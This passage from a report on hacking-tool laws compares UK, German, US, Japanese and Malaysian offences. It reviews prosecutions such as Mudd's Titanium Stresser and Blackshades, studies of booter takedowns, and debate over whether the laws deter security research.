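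This resolved the professor's and the Linux user's complaints, so the court did not have to decide whether the professor had accepted that some students would break the law. The security company's malicious programs were more difficult because their origin suggested that somebody had written them for crime, but the mental element of the offence protected the manager.

The court started from the view of most German scholars that conditional intent is enough. A person has conditional intent if they expect someone to use the program for crime and accept that outcome, even if they do not want it. This standard is lower than the direct intent the Convention requires, as the professor had complained. But the company's testers worked with their clients' consent, so the use they expected was not a crime. They could obtain malicious programs for this work even from a forum whose other visitors were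 probably criminals. The court suggested that they reduce any remaining risk by documenting their procedures and each client's permission.

The testers' legal position changes if they pass a malicious program on to people they have no reason to trust. The court agreed with the justice ministry that posting such a program freely on the internet suggests conditional intent, because the person posting it can no longer tell who will get it.

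### The United States

US federal law has no general offence of making or supplying hacking tools. Congress has passed separate laws on passwords, telephone fraud equipment and eavesdropping devices, each requiring a different mental element.

The main federal hacking statute is section 1030 (govinfo, *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure § 1030*). Subsection (a)(6) punishes people who knowingly, and with intent to defraud, traffic in "any password or similar information" that gives access to a computer without authorisation. The maximum sentence for a first offence is one year in prison. To traffic means to transfer something to another person, or to get control of it in order to transfer it, so acquiring a stolen password for one's own use is not trafficking. The subsection doesn't mention programs, so a prosecutor using it against the seller of an attack program would have to argue that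 the program was "similar information".

Section 1029 covers fraud with access devices such as card numbers and phone identifiers, and govinfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure § 1029* sets out two offences in it that bear on tools. One, subsection (a)(4), applies to equipment "designed or primarily used" for making access devices, genuine or counterfeit, and requires intent to defraud. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *Device-Making Equipment—Illegal Possession or Production*, defines intent to defraud as intent to deprive a victim of money or property by deception. An honest card manufacturer can therefore own the same machines without committing this offence.

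Subsection (a)(9) is much closer to a possession ban. It covers hardware or software configured to change a phone's identifying numbers so that the phone can get service without authorisation. The defendant must know about the configuration but need not intend to defraud anyone, a requirement Congress dropped in 1998. The maximum sentence for a first offence is 15 years, more than seven times the British maximum for supplying hacking tools.

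Researchers have a statutory defence to (a)(9) if they can prove that it is more likely than not that they acted for research or development connected with a lawful purpose. The defence isn't available to anyone who produced or trafficked in the software. Since the statute defines "produce" to include altering and duplicating, a researcher who makes a copy for a colleague may lose the defence.

Under govinfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure § 2512*, it is a crime to make, possess, sell or send a device whose design makes it "primarily useful" for secretly intercepting communications. Holders can be guilty even if they don't plan to listen to anybody, as long as they know or have reason to know that this is the device's main use. A shopkeeper who never thought about it can therefore be guilty if the use was obvious. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. The law exempts phone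 and internet companies, government agencies and their contractors in the normal course of their work, but not independent security testers.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Scope of 18 U.S.C § 2512 Prohibitions*, an archived note for prosecutors, gives examples from the 1968 Senate report on the law. The ban covers a transmitter disguised as a martini olive and microphones hidden in cuff links or cigarette packs. It doesn't cover the directional microphones that broadcasters use at sports events, although a spy could use them too. The test is easier to apply to disguised microphones than to software, because only a person who wants to listen secretly needs one. The statute also bans advertising any device, even an ordinary one, for secret interception.

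### Japan and Malaysia

Japan defines malicious software by its effect on the person whose computer runs it. A 2011 amendment to the Penal Code made it an offence to create or provide a program that gives a computer improper commands, so that it acts against its user's intentions or fails to act on them. The person must lack a legitimate reason and must intend the program to run on other people's computers. The maximum sentence is three years in prison for creating or providing such a program, and two for obtaining or storing one with the same purpose. A tester whose client has agreed to the test has a legitimate reason. This definition raises a different problem from the German one. Courts must decide what an ordinary user expects a computer to do, but most users have little idea what their programs do in the background.

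Malaysia's government introduced a Cybercrime Bill in June 2026, with the remaining lower-house readings scheduled for 1 July. The bill would replace a 1997 Act and allow Malaysia to meet its obligations under the Budapest and UN conventions, according to *Cybercrime Bill 2026, To Strengthen Digital Security, Tabled For First Reading Today* (2026), a report by the national news agency, Bernama. Of the offences Bernama describes, clause 19 is the closest to a tool offence. It would punish people who disclose a National Digital Identity password, or give someone access, while knowing or having reasonable grounds to believe that the access will be used for an offence. A person who had reasonable grounds to believe this but did not realise it could therefore be guilty. The maximum penalty would be three years in prison and a fine of 100,000 ringgit.

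| Law | Acts covered | Mental element | Design test | Exemption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budapest Convention, Article 6 | Making, supplying, obtaining for use, possessing | Direct intent that someone commit a computer crime | Yes, for programs; none for passwords | Authorised testing and protection |
| EU Directive, Article 7 | As above, without possession | Direct intent | Same as Budapest | Mandated testing, in the recitals |
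| UN Convention, Article 11 | Similar to Budapest | Intent | Same as Budapest | Authorised testing and protection |
| UK, section 3A | Making, adapting, supplying, obtaining | Intent; for suppliers, belief that criminal use is likely | None | None written in |
| Germany, section 202c | Making, obtaining, supplying | Conditional intent, on the prevailing view | Yes, for programs: maker's criminal aim, visible from outside | None written in, but authorised tests lack the intent |
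| US, section 1029(a)(9) | Making, using, trafficking, possessing | Knowledge of the configuration | Yes: configured to alter phone identifiers | Phone carriers; limited research defence |
| US, section 1030(a)(6) | Trafficking in passwords or similar information | Intent to defraud | None | Authorised law enforcement and intelligence work |
| US, section 2512 | Making, possessing, selling, sending, advertising | Knowledge, or reason to know, of the design | Yes: "primarily useful" for secret interception | Communications providers, government and their contractors |
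| Japan, Penal Code | Creating, providing, obtaining, storing | Purpose of running it on others' computers | Yes: acts against the user's intentions | Legitimate reason |
| Malaysia, clause 19 of the 2026 bill | Disclosing a digital identity password or giving access | Knowledge, or reasonable grounds to believe | None | None reported |

### One program under two laws

Suppose a security consultant writes a password-cracking program. Well-run websites store scrambled versions of their users' passwords, so the program guesses a password, scrambles the guess the same way and checks for a match. The consultant runs it on clients' systems to find employees with weak passwords, but a thief could run it on a password file stolen from any company. The consultant first posts the program on a public website, and later sends a faster version only to 40 professional testers after checking their identities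 and employers.

In Britain, the public posting is an offer to supply, so subsection (2) of section 3A applies if the consultant believed criminal use was likely. Suppose 10,000 people download the program and one in a thousand is a criminal. Any particular copy is very unlikely to be used in a crime, but at least one almost certainly will be. The consultant's position depends on whether "article" means each copy or the program as a whole, which the Act does not settle. The prosecutors' questions about legitimate use suggest that they would look at users in general, which helps the consultant. It counts against the consultant that the posting was open to anyone and the program had no established user base. If the consultant only suspected that a few criminals might download it, there is no offence. A message to a friend saying that most of the downloads were probably going to criminals would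 be strong evidence of belief.

The faster version is legally much safer to distribute. The consultant's checks on the 40 recipients are good evidence that the consultant believed they would use it lawfully, and the consultant stays innocent even if one of them later commits a crime with it. But if a tester on the list mentions a plan to break into a former employer's network and the consultant still sends the program, the checks are no protection.

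In Germany, the first question is what the program is for, not who receives it. The consultant wrote it to audit clients' passwords, and nothing about its form or publicity shows a criminal aim, so it is a dual-use tool, which section 202c does not cover. The consultant may post it publicly, even if they expect some misuse.

The result changes if the consultant advertises the program as a way to get into an ex-partner's email. The advertisement is outward evidence that the maker built the program for crime, so the court's narrow reading no longer protects it. If the consultant posts the program publicly, a court could readily find conditional intent. Sending the program to the 40 testers for authorised work would still be lawful, because the consultant would not expect a crime. The consultant could also commit the offence by posting a client's cracked passwords alongside the program, because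 the design test doesn't apply to passwords.

The two laws also differ on a criminal who downloads the original program. In Britain, a thief who downloads it to crack a stolen password file and get into people's accounts is guilty under subsection (3) as soon as the download finishes. In Germany, section 202c does not cover the program, so prosecutors would need evidence of some other offence, such as getting into the accounts.

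## Who has been prosecuted over hacking tools?

British courts deal with about 50 people a year whose main charge is computer misuse, and very few of those cases concern a hacking tool. In the best-documented British and American tool cases, most defendants had hacked with the tool or sold it to many customers, and nearly all pleaded guilty. Police have also seized websites that sell cyberattacks, and researchers have measured how much attacks fell afterwards.

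### How many cases reach court

The figures below cover England and Wales from 2008, when section 3A came into force there. Those up to 2015 come from the wiki page *Computer Misuse Act 1990* by the Open Rights Group, a digital rights campaign group, which took them from Hansard, the record of Parliament. The Register's *Guilty of hacking in the UK?* (2019) counted 51 prosecutions in 2018 and 422 since 2008, which leaves about 124 for 2016 and 2017 together. The later figures come from ITPro's *Less than 1% of computer hacking offences resulted in prosecution in 2019* and Vumetric's *UK Computer Misuse Act convictions declined last year despite pandemic explosion* (2021).

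| Year | People prosecuted | People found guilty |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 17 | 12 |
| 2009 | 19 | 10 |
| 2010 | 10 | 18 |
| 2011 | 11 | 11 |
| 2012 | 25 | 27 |
| 2013 | 55 | 40 |
| 2014 | 53 | 38 |
| 2015 | 57 | 35 |
| 2016 and 2017 | about 124 in total | no figure |
| 2018 | 51 | 45 |
| 2019 | 57 | no figure |
| 2020 | 45 | about 43 |

Convictions outnumber prosecutions in 2010 and 2012 because a case can start in one year and finish in the next. Counts also differ between sources. ITPro, citing the law firm RPC, gives 65 prosecutions for 2018 instead of 51. By any of these counts, prosecutions are rare compared with reported crime. ITPro compares the 57 prosecutions in 2019 with 17,600 reported cases of hacking, about one prosecution for every 300 cases. Even fewer people go to prison. Of the 45 people convicted in 2018, nine went straight to prison and 12 received suspended sentences.

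Official figures after 2020 are harder to compare. The Solicitor General told Parliament that 992 offences under the Act reached a first hearing between April 2020 and March 2025, with between 179 and 232 a year, according to Parallel Parliament's *Cybercrime* (2025), which republishes parliamentary answers. The figures count offences rather than people, and the Crown Prosecution Service holds no data on how the cases ended. When an MP asked in December 2025 how many cyber criminals were convicted in 2022, 2023 and 2024, the justice ministry gave no numbers and pointed to its published statistics.

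Counting offences gives a much higher total than counting people. Wilson's Oxford doctoral thesis, *Computer (Mis)use and the Law* (2019), found that prosecutors recorded 218 offences under the Act in 2013, while the ministry counted 55 prosecutions. The ministry counts a case only if the computer offence is the main charge, so Wilson inferred, with limited confidence, that the other 163 offences may have accompanied something more serious, such as fraud. Some of the gap probably arises because one defendant can face several charges. Lewys Martin, who was sentenced that year, had faced 17 under the Act.

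Both counts miss some hacking. The CPS's *Computer Misuse Act prosecutions*, an undated reply to a freedom of information request, says that when someone hacks a computer to commit another crime, prosecutors normally charge only the other crime. For example, a blackmailer who steals data from a company's network would normally be charged only with blackmail.

There is no comparable yearly series for section 3A. The justice ministry's data tool lists it as a separate offence, but the ministry's 2021 answer in Parallel Parliament's *Cybercrime* (2021) cites the tool without giving a number. In 2020, unauthorised access accounted for 33 of the 45 prosecutions, so section 3A could have been the main charge in at most 12. Dorset Police recorded six offences of making, adapting or supplying a tool between January 2019 and November 2025, though a recorded offence may not lead to a prosecution.

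Wilson reported in a 2019 thesis that there had been very few section 3A prosecutions and that all had ended in guilty pleas. The thesis cites three defendants but omits Adam Mudd and two men involved in the TalkTalk hack, who had all admitted section 3A offences by then. One of the three is Glen Mangham, who hacked Facebook, but the Crown Prosecution Service describes his convictions as falling under sections 1 and 3.

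### The British cases

Lewys Martin launched denial-of-service attacks on the websites of Oxford University, Cambridge University and Kent Police in 2011 and 2012. Such attacks flood a website with so much traffic that genuine visitors can't get through. He was charged under section 3A over two programs on his computer equipment. Jaindos launches denial-of-service attacks, and CyberGhost hides its user's location, which many people want for ordinary privacy.

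There was plenty of evidence of how Martin meant to use the programs. According to the Court of Appeal's *Regina v Lewys Stephen Martin* (2013), Martin had used CyberGhost during an attack on Oxford, sent the universities taunting emails signed SL1NK, and phoned the BBC to boast about the attack on the police. At Martin's grandparents' home, police found a handwritten list headed "Possible Targets" that included the CIA, the BBC and Sony. Martin pleaded guilty to nine offences and was sentenced to two years in prison. The sentence for each program was four months, served at the same time as the others, so the tool charges added nothing to the total.

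Those two charges might have raised a problem at trial. Until 2015, obtaining a tool for one's own attacks was not an offence under section 3A. The judgment records only that Martin had installed the two programs, and does not describe Martin making, altering or supplying them. Because Martin pleaded guilty, the court never had to decide which part of section 3A applied.

Adam Mudd was 16 when he began offending. He created the Titanium Stresser, a website that sold denial-of-service attacks by subscription. Such sites are known as booters or stressers, and their operators often claim that customers use them to test their own servers. The Court of Appeal found that the site had 112,298 registered users and had been used for 1,738,828 attacks (*Regina v Adam Lewis Christopher Mudd*, 2017). Mudd received about £248,000 from this and similar tools, although PayPal froze most of the money.

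Mudd first told the police that creating the program had involved no crime. The evidence against this was unusually full:

- Databases on Mudd's computer listed the paying customers and the victims they had attacked.
- Skype messages showed Mudd selling time on the service in the knowledge that buyers wanted it for attacks.
- Mudd had personally launched 593 attacks, including one on their own college.
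- Mudd had opened 328 PayPal accounts under false details.
- When a customer called "Chicken Putty" asked whether Mudd realised that this could mean jail, Mudd answered yes.

The sentencing judge concluded that the product's "sole purpose" was to enable attacks. Mudd pleaded guilty to carrying out attacks, making and supplying a tool under section 3A, and concealing the proceeds. He was sentenced to 24 months' detention, which the appeal court cut to 21. The sentence for the section 3A charge was nine months, again served concurrently with the others. The judge took account of Mudd's age and autism, and would have given an adult without these difficulties about six years after a trial.

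Section 3A also covers stolen data, as the case of two friends from Tamworth shows. Matthew Hanley joined an attack on the phone company TalkTalk in October 2015 and gave Connor Allsopp a file with the personal and financial details of 8,000 customers. Allsopp passed it to a fraudster, received other files in return and gave those to Hanley. One contained about 492,000 email addresses and their passwords. The Court of Appeal's *Regina v Connor Douglas Allsopp* (2019) records that these files proved nearly worthless, but supplying them for use in hacking was still an offence.

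Hanley had wiped his computer, and Allsopp said his own had burned in a house fire. Police reconstructed the exchange from Skype, where Hanley had warned Allsopp not to sell the customer file for less than £1,000. Hanley was sentenced to 12 months and Allsopp to eight. The fraud charges determined the length of both sentences, partly because judges had sentencing guidelines for supplying articles for use in fraud but none for Computer Misuse Act offences. Allsopp's seven-month sentence under section 3A of that Act ran at the same time as the eight months.

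### The American cases

The United States has no general offence covering hacking tools. Prosecutors there have mostly charged sellers with joining or assisting their customers' hacking, and have used the ban on interception devices against people who sell spyware.

| Defendant | Tool | Main charges | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alex Yücel | Blackshades, for controlling other computers | Distributing malicious software | Guilty plea; 57 months (2015) |
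| Taylor Huddleston | NanoCore, for controlling other computers | Aiding and abetting computer intrusions | Guilty plea; 33 months (2018) |
| Colton Grubbs | LuminosityLink, for controlling other computers | Conspiracies to hack and to launder money; hiding property from seizure | Guilty plea; 30 months (2018) |
| Ruslans Bondars | Scan4You, for testing malware against antivirus products | Conspiracies to hack and to commit wire fraud; aiding intrusion | Jury conviction; 14 years (2018) |
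| Marcus Hutchins | Kronos, for stealing bank logins | Conspiracy; distributing an interception device | Guilty plea; time served (2019) |
| Hammad Akbar | StealthGenie, a phone spyware app | Selling and advertising an interception device | Guilty plea; time served and a $500,000 fine (2014) |
| Bryan Fleming | pcTattletale, spyware for computers and phones | Charges that included selling and advertising surveillance software | Guilty plea (2026) |

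Blackshades, NanoCore and LuminosityLink all let a user control someone else's computer remotely. An IT department can use such a program to repair a laptop in another city, and a blackmailer can use it to copy files and switch on the webcam. Because the sellers could point to a lawful market, prosecutors needed evidence that they were serving the criminal one.

Blackshades made that easy because it had a function that locked the victim's files and displayed a ransom demand, which no repair technician needs. Yücel ran it as a business with paid customer service staff and sold copies for about $40. In May 2014, police forces in more than a dozen countries arrested over 90 people, many of them customers.

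NanoCore is a harder case. Huddleston, its developer, from Arkansas, publicly maintained that it was a cheap remote-support program for people who could not afford the established products. Huddleston also claimed to have disabled the copies of buyers who turned out to be hacking, which is some evidence of good faith but also shows that Huddleston knew some buyers were hacking. However, NanoCore could steal passwords, and Huddleston had advertised it on HackForums, a large English-language hacking forum. Huddleston also ran a licensing service that another developer used to sell a program for secretly recording keystrokes. Huddleston pleaded guilty and admitted intending NanoCore to be used for crime, so no jury weighed the public explanation against the other evidence.

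Selling a tool on HackForums is weak evidence by itself that the seller wants criminal customers. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) describes the forum as a long-standing centre for low-level cybercrime, but notes that most of its users are not provably involved in any crime. A seller there can expect more criminal customers than a seller at a trade fair, but that is far from wanting their business.

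What sellers tell their customers is better evidence. Grubbs, from Kentucky, described LuminosityLink as a tool for system administrators and sold it for about $40 to more than 6,000 people. But according to the plea agreement, Grubbs knew that many buyers were breaking into computers and helped them use the program to do it. A seller who explains how to install a program without the computer's owner noticing expects customers to use it on other people's computers without permission. When Grubbs learned that the FBI was about to search their apartment, Grubbs asked a roommate to hide a laptop. This suggests a guilty conscience, although a frightened seller of lawful software might do the same.

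Bondars's service, Scan4You, let malware authors upload their programs and told them which antivirus products would detect them. It never touched a victim's computer. Legitimate scanning services do something similar, but they share what they receive with antivirus companies. Scan4You promised not to, which is useful mainly to people who want their programs to stay undetected. Its customers included hackers who stole about 40 million payment card numbers from an American retailer. The court attributed $20.5 billion of losses to the service, which helps to explain why Bondars received 14 years.

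Hutchins was a British security researcher who became famous in May 2017 for stopping WannaCry, a ransomware outbreak that had disrupted British hospitals. The FBI arrested him three months later over malware written several years before. The evidence included old online chats with the person who sold the Kronos malware, and a recorded phone call from jail in which Hutchins said he had written code that ended up in banking malware. He argued that the interception charges should be dismissed because software is not a "device", but the judge refused. Hutchins then pleaded guilty to two of ten charges, and the judge imposed no further time in custody.

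The spyware prosecutions relied heavily on advertising. Under the interception statute, a seller need only have had reason to know the product's main use, so the seller's marketing can prove most of the case. Akbar's business plan for StealthGenie identified people who suspected their partners of cheating as a major market. Fleming offered pcTattletale to parents and employers, who can have lawful reasons for monitoring, but also promoted it for catching unfaithful spouses. The two guilty pleas came more than 11 years apart, although many companies sold similar products in between.

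### What the guilty pleas leave open

Of the four defendants in Britain and the seven in the United States, only Bondars went to trial. British courts shorten sentences for guilty pleas, and did so by a third for Allsopp, a quarter for Mudd and a fifth for Hanley. A defendant whose own messages describe the crime also has little to gain from a trial.

As a result, British courts have hardly interpreted section 3A. Mudd's customers paid for time on the Titanium Stresser and did not receive a copy. A court might well decide that this counts as supplying an article, and the appeal judges described Mudd as supplying the program, but nobody argued the point. Martin's case would have let a court consider how the section applies to a privacy tool with many lawful users. The section makes it an offence to supply a tool in the belief that criminal use is likely, but none of the four British pleas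 required a judge to explain what "likely" means, because the evidence showed that the suppliers knew about the crimes.

All four British defendants also faced charges for conduct beyond the tool itself. Martin and Mudd had carried out attacks, Hanley had hacked TalkTalk, and Allsopp had supplied data for fraud. The American interception cases come closest to punishing the sale of a tool by itself. None of the 11 was prosecuted for publishing a program meant for security testing, so these cases offer little guidance on how a jury would treat someone who was.

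### Did prosecutions reduce the trade?

Remote access programs were still sold after the Blackshades arrests, including NanoCore, LuminosityLink and a similar program called Imminent Monitor. In November 2019 an operation led by the Australian police shut Imminent Monitor down. More than 14,500 people in 124 countries had bought it, some for as little as $25. Police arrested 13 people and stopped existing copies from working, and Australian police charged the alleged developer in 2022. Disabling the copies was important because an arrest doesn't disable software that buyers already have. But counts of buyers and arrests don't show how many buyers moved to another program.

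The evidence on booters is much better, because researchers can count attacks from outside. Many booters use reflection. The attacker sends a small request to a badly configured server, forging the victim's address as the sender, and the server sends a much larger reply to the victim. Researchers run decoy servers, called honeypots, that appear to be exploitable in this way and record the victims' addresses.

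In 2019, Collier, Thomas and colleagues, in *Booting the Booters*, used honeypot records from 2014 onwards, together with the running totals that booters publish to attract customers. They modelled the weekly number of reflected attacks between June 2016 and April 2019. The model predicts the logarithm of each week's total from a steady trend, the month, Easter and a term for each period in which attacks fell unusually low. That last term measures the size of the fall. For the weeks after an FBI operation in December 2018 it was −0.393, and since e to the power of −0.393 is about 0.675, attacks were roughly 32 per cent lower than expected. Five falls were statistically significant:

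| Event | Fall in attacks | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| HackForums closes its section for booters, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks |
| Sentencing of a British man linked to the vDOS booter, December 2017 | 24% | 3 weeks |
| Police take down the Webstresser booter, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks |
| Sentencing over the Mirai attack software, and other actions, October 2018 | 40% | 8 weeks |
| FBI seizes 15 booter domains and arrests three operators, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks |

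Some of the matches could be coincidence, because the researchers looked for periods with unusually few attacks first and then matched them to events, and police actions came every few months. Differences between countries make the link more convincing. After the Webstresser takedown, attacks fell in the United States and much of Europe, but the fall in Russia was not significant. Attacks on the Netherlands, whose police had led the operation, rose by 146 per cent, presumably in revenge.

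Collier and colleagues concluded that court cases had no consistent effect on attacks. The largest fall followed the Mirai sentencing, but its size varied greatly between countries and other events were disrupting the market at the same time. No significant fall followed Mudd's sentencing, although the judge had said that the punishment must include "a real element of deterrence" and the press reported it widely. Many other sentences in the booter trade were light. The British operator of four booters, including Netspoof, received a suspended sentence and 100 hours of unpaid work.

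The longest-lasting effect came without a prosecution, when the owner of HackForums closed the site's booter section after a phone call with an FBI agent. Customers lost the place where they compared services. A 2017 study of vDOS, which Collier and colleagues cite, found that the booter was also vulnerable to losing a payment service. When PayPal closed accounts linked to it, only 11 per cent of the customers who had paid that way switched to Bitcoin.

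Advertising also slowed the growth in attacks. From December 2017 to June 2018 the UK's National Crime Agency bought Google adverts warning people in Britain who searched for booters that the attacks are illegal. On an index set to 100 for both countries in June 2016, the slope of the British trend fell from 3.2 in 2017 to −0.1 during the campaign, while the American slope rose from 5.3 to 6.8. The adverts cost a few thousand pounds, and growth resumed within months of their ending. Collier and colleagues attribute the effect to a common belief among booter customers that buying an attack is harmless and more or less legal. The maximum sentence gives customers who believe this no reason to stop.

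Police tried a larger operation in December 2022, seizing 49 domains belonging to 48 booters, about half of those then running. They seized 13 more domains in May 2023. Vu and colleagues studied the results with a similar model and four datasets covering July 2021 to June 2023. Some of the researchers had helped the police monitor and rank the booters beforehand, which would give them a reason to hope for a large effect, but they found a modest one. The right-hand column converts their model's estimates into percentages.

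| Source of data | Weekly attacks before and after the first seizures | Fall after allowing for trend and season |
|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch honeypots | 45,000 to 25,000 | 39% |
| AmpPot honeypots | 80,000 to 40,000 | 43% |
| Alerts from NETSCOUT, a security company (reflection and similar attacks) | 100,000 to 70,000 | 16% |
| Booters' own totals | 55 million to 45 million | 13% |

All four falls were statistically significant, but they lasted about six weeks at most. Part of the effect may be seasonal, because attacks often drop around Christmas and two of the four sources also showed a significant fall in December 2021, when there was no takedown. The second wave of seizures made no significant difference in any of the data.

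Of the 48 booters seized in the first wave, 25 returned, half of them within 19 hours, and most used nearly the same web address with a different ending. All 11 seized in the second wave returned, with a median time of 42 hours. The new sites attracted 80 to 90 per cent fewer visits than the old ones had. Total attacks nevertheless recovered after the first wave, because new, smaller booters set up. The two largest booters, which accounted for over half of self-reported attacks, survived both waves, but after the first they did not take over the seized booters' share of the market.

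Police action changed some minds. Vu and colleagues read booter discussions on HackForums and found that the once widespread claim that booters are legal had become much rarer. Users also seemed more worried about arrest than in a study five years earlier. One of the 23 operators who did not return after the first wave wrote that the income was illegal, risky and unsustainable, and included a link to the FBI's announcement.

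When an operator leaves, the software can stay in circulation. After giving up, two of the operators advertised their domains and source code for sale or looked for freelance work. Mirai's creator published the source code for the program, which takes over insecure devices and uses them to launch attacks, on HackForums in September 2016. Collier and colleagues think the creator feared arrest and wanted an innocent explanation for having a copy. Three weeks later, somebody used Mirai to attack the internet company Dyn, which cut off access to Twitter, Netflix and PayPal for many users.

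## Do these laws deter legitimate security work?

British security researchers say that computer crime law makes them abandon useful work, and a few programmers have withdrawn tools for fear of it. Most of the evidence comes from two small surveys by a campaign group, and it concerns unauthorised access to other people's computers, not the supply of tools. Critics of the tool offences say that the wording covers ordinary software, that the meaning of "likely" is unclear, that researchers hold back as a result, and that police and prosecutors have too much discretion.

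### Does the wording cover ordinary software?

Section 3A of the UK's Computer Misuse Act applies to "any article", which includes the programs that testers use every day. In *Reforming the UK's Computer Misuse Act*, based on its response to a 2021 government call for evidence, Rapid7 objects most to subsection (2), which makes it an offence to supply an article believing that criminal use is likely. Rapid7 thinks this endangers open-source testing tools and proof-of-concept code, which demonstrates that a flaw is real by exploiting it. The company has a commercial interest because it owns Metasploit, a widely used collection of attack programs.

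The usual reply is that the mental element protects honest suppliers, since suspecting misuse is not enough for an offence. This protection works well for a programming language such as Perl, whose users are overwhelmingly ordinary programmers. It works less well for proof-of-concept code published soon after a flaw becomes known, when many system owners have not yet installed the fix. The author may well believe that criminals will use the code, and subsection (2) makes no exception for people who publish it so that defenders can check their own systems.

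Rapid7 proposed exempting an article that is capable of legitimate use, is intended for such use by its creator or supplier, and is widely available. The exemption would not apply to anything made or supplied solely for crime. Since almost every program has some legitimate use, the supplier's intention would usually decide the case. Rapid7 points out that subsection (1) would still punish suppliers who intend a crime. The exemption would mainly protect suppliers who are indifferent to crime, such as a seller who hopes for lawful customers but believes that most buyers are criminals.

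The requirement of wide availability would also exclude a program sent only to 40 vetted testers, even though prosecutors treat a vetted list as a sign of innocence. A program posted for anyone to download could qualify.

Parliament knew about the problem when it created the offence. In a House of Lords debate republished by Parallel Parliament (2025), the Earl of Erroll recalled that critics had been "deeply unhappy" but accepted the law because otherwise nobody could act against freely available hacking tools. He said this left people with good intentions without a defence.

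### How likely is "likely"?

While the bill was going through Parliament, the Home Office suggested that "likely" would mean a 50 per cent chance and promised guidance to make the law clear to suppliers. The guidance, published on 31 December 2007, did not mention the 50 per cent figure. Richard Clayton, a Cambridge security researcher, pointed out the omission on the blog Light Blue Touchpaper.

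A 50 per cent test would have settled little, because the Act does not say whether "article" means each copy of a program or the program as a whole. If one download in a thousand goes to a criminal, each copy has a 0.1 per cent chance of reaching one, but the chance that at least one of *n* copies does is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which passes 50 per cent at 693 downloads. The test would therefore clear nearly every public tool if it applied to copies, but put anyone who publishes a popular one at legal risk if it applied to programs.

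One reader of Clayton's post quoted a passage from the guidance that also told prosecutors that many tools are dual-use and that prosecutors "need to ascertain that the suspect has a criminal intent". Subsection (2) requires no such intent, so a researcher who relies on the passage is relying on prosecutors to charge fewer people than the law allows. Prosecutors can rewrite their guidance at any time.

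Readers also disagreed about whether signed promises would help. Clayton suggested that hacking conference organisers could include a session on the Act and ask everyone to sign a promise to obey it. Another reader replied that a supplier who collects such promises can no longer claim not to have foreseen misuse. But foreseeing that somebody might break the law is different from believing that somebody probably will. The promises would be modest evidence of care, and would count for little if the organiser had other reasons to think a particular attendee was a criminal.

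Researchers who publish for strangers are right to complain about vagueness, because they cannot calculate their risk and the British guilty pleas left the word undefined.

### Do researchers hold back?

The clearest cases of people withdrawing security work came in Germany in 2007, around the time its new offence on hacking tools, section 202c of the Criminal Code, took effect. Stefan Esser, a researcher who had spent a month publishing flaws in the web programming language PHP, took down the accompanying attack code. Michael Rossberg left KisMAC, a program for finding and testing wireless networks, and handed it to a developer abroad. In Britain, a commenter on Clayton's post wrote that their organisation had removed its downloads page and would probably not restore it until a court or an official body clarified the law.

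These people acted before they knew how courts would read the law, and in Germany the risk turned out to be smaller than they had feared. The Federal Constitutional Court decided in 2009 that section 202c does not cover dual-use tools. Journalists had already tested the law by filing complaints. The website TecChannel reported the federal information security agency for helping people obtain John the Ripper, a password cracker, and the editor of the magazine *iX* reported himself for distributing security tools with an issue. Prosecutors declined to pursue either complaint. Their decisions were encouraging for other publishers but did not bind other prosecutors or any court.

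The broader evidence comes from CyberUp, a British campaign for a statutory defence. Its backers include NCC Group, F-Secure and other security companies that would benefit from looser rules, as well as the trade bodies techUK and CREST (NCC Group, *The only way is cyber up*). *Time for reform?* (CyberUp Campaign and techUK, 2020) reports a survey with 46 respondents. The two groups circulated it through their own newsletters, mailing lists and social media, so people already unhappy with the Act were more likely to see it. *Bringing the UK's cyber laws into the 21st century* (CyberUp Campaign, 2023) reports another CyberUp survey, with 79 respondents, but far fewer people answered many of its questions.

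| Year | Finding | Reported share | Number of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Worried about breaking the law during research | 80% | 46 took part in the survey |
| 2020 | Organisation sure it had lost contracts to firms abroad | 27% | 3 of 11 |
| 2023 | Threat intelligence researchers worried about breaching the Act by accident | 71% | 10 of 14 |
| 2023 | Organisation had lost contracts or customers to foreign firms because of the Act | 30% | 6 of 20 |
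| 2023 | Organisation had lost 50 or more employees to countries with looser laws | 17% | 3 of 17 |

The 71 per cent includes people who worried only "occasionally". Even if CyberUp had picked the 14 researchers at random, the true share could be anywhere from about 45 to 88 per cent. CyberUp still applied the answers about lost business to all 1,979 British security firms and estimated that the Act put up to £3 billion of revenue at risk.

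The most important finding is that researchers said in 2023 they had abandoned or never started about a third of their threat intelligence investigations (which study attackers and their methods) and over a third of their vulnerability research because they feared breaching the Act. CyberUp does not say how many researchers reported this. It also claims that vulnerability research would have produced at least three times the benefit under a better law. But if researchers gave up a third of the work, restoring it would increase the total amount of work by only half.

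Some of these figures have lost qualifications when repeated. According to the 2023 report, two-thirds of respondents to the Home Office's call for evidence raised concerns about the Act's protections or asked for them to be clarified. CyberUp Campaign's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill submission* (2026) says the same two-thirds "believed the current Act does not provide sufficient protection". The submission also repeats the 71 per cent figure to Parliament without mentioning that it represents ten people.

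The 2020 survey, in which professionals judged whether eight common activities were illegal, provides better evidence of confusion. They disagreed about port scanning, which 38 per cent thought was a breach of the Act and 44 per cent thought was not. They also disagreed about looking for flaws in a product whose maker has no policy for receiving reports, which 28 per cent thought was a breach and 38 per cent thought was not. Of the 32 people who answered a question about their own knowledge, 19 said they had a firm understanding of what the Act allows, so some of the disagreement was probably between people who felt sure.

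None of the eight activities involved making or supplying a tool, and the 2023 report has no findings on tool supply. The surveys give reasonable grounds to think that the rules on unauthorised access discourage some research. But the evidence that section 3A does so is a handful of individual stories, and most people who might have withdrawn a tool would have had no reason to announce it.

### Do police and prosecutors have too much discretion?

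Rapid7 concedes that British police and prosecutors do not seem to pursue good-faith researchers recklessly. It still objects to the legal uncertainty, and a researcher can have a bad experience long before any charge. Computer Weekly's *Computer Misuse Act reform to move forward in National Security Bill* retells the account of Simon Whittaker, a security consultant in Belfast, who said police came to the door after wrongly linking Whittaker's research to the 2017 WannaCry ransomware outbreak. The visit did not lead to a conviction, but Whittaker says researchers still worry about breaching the Act when they should be concentrating on their work.

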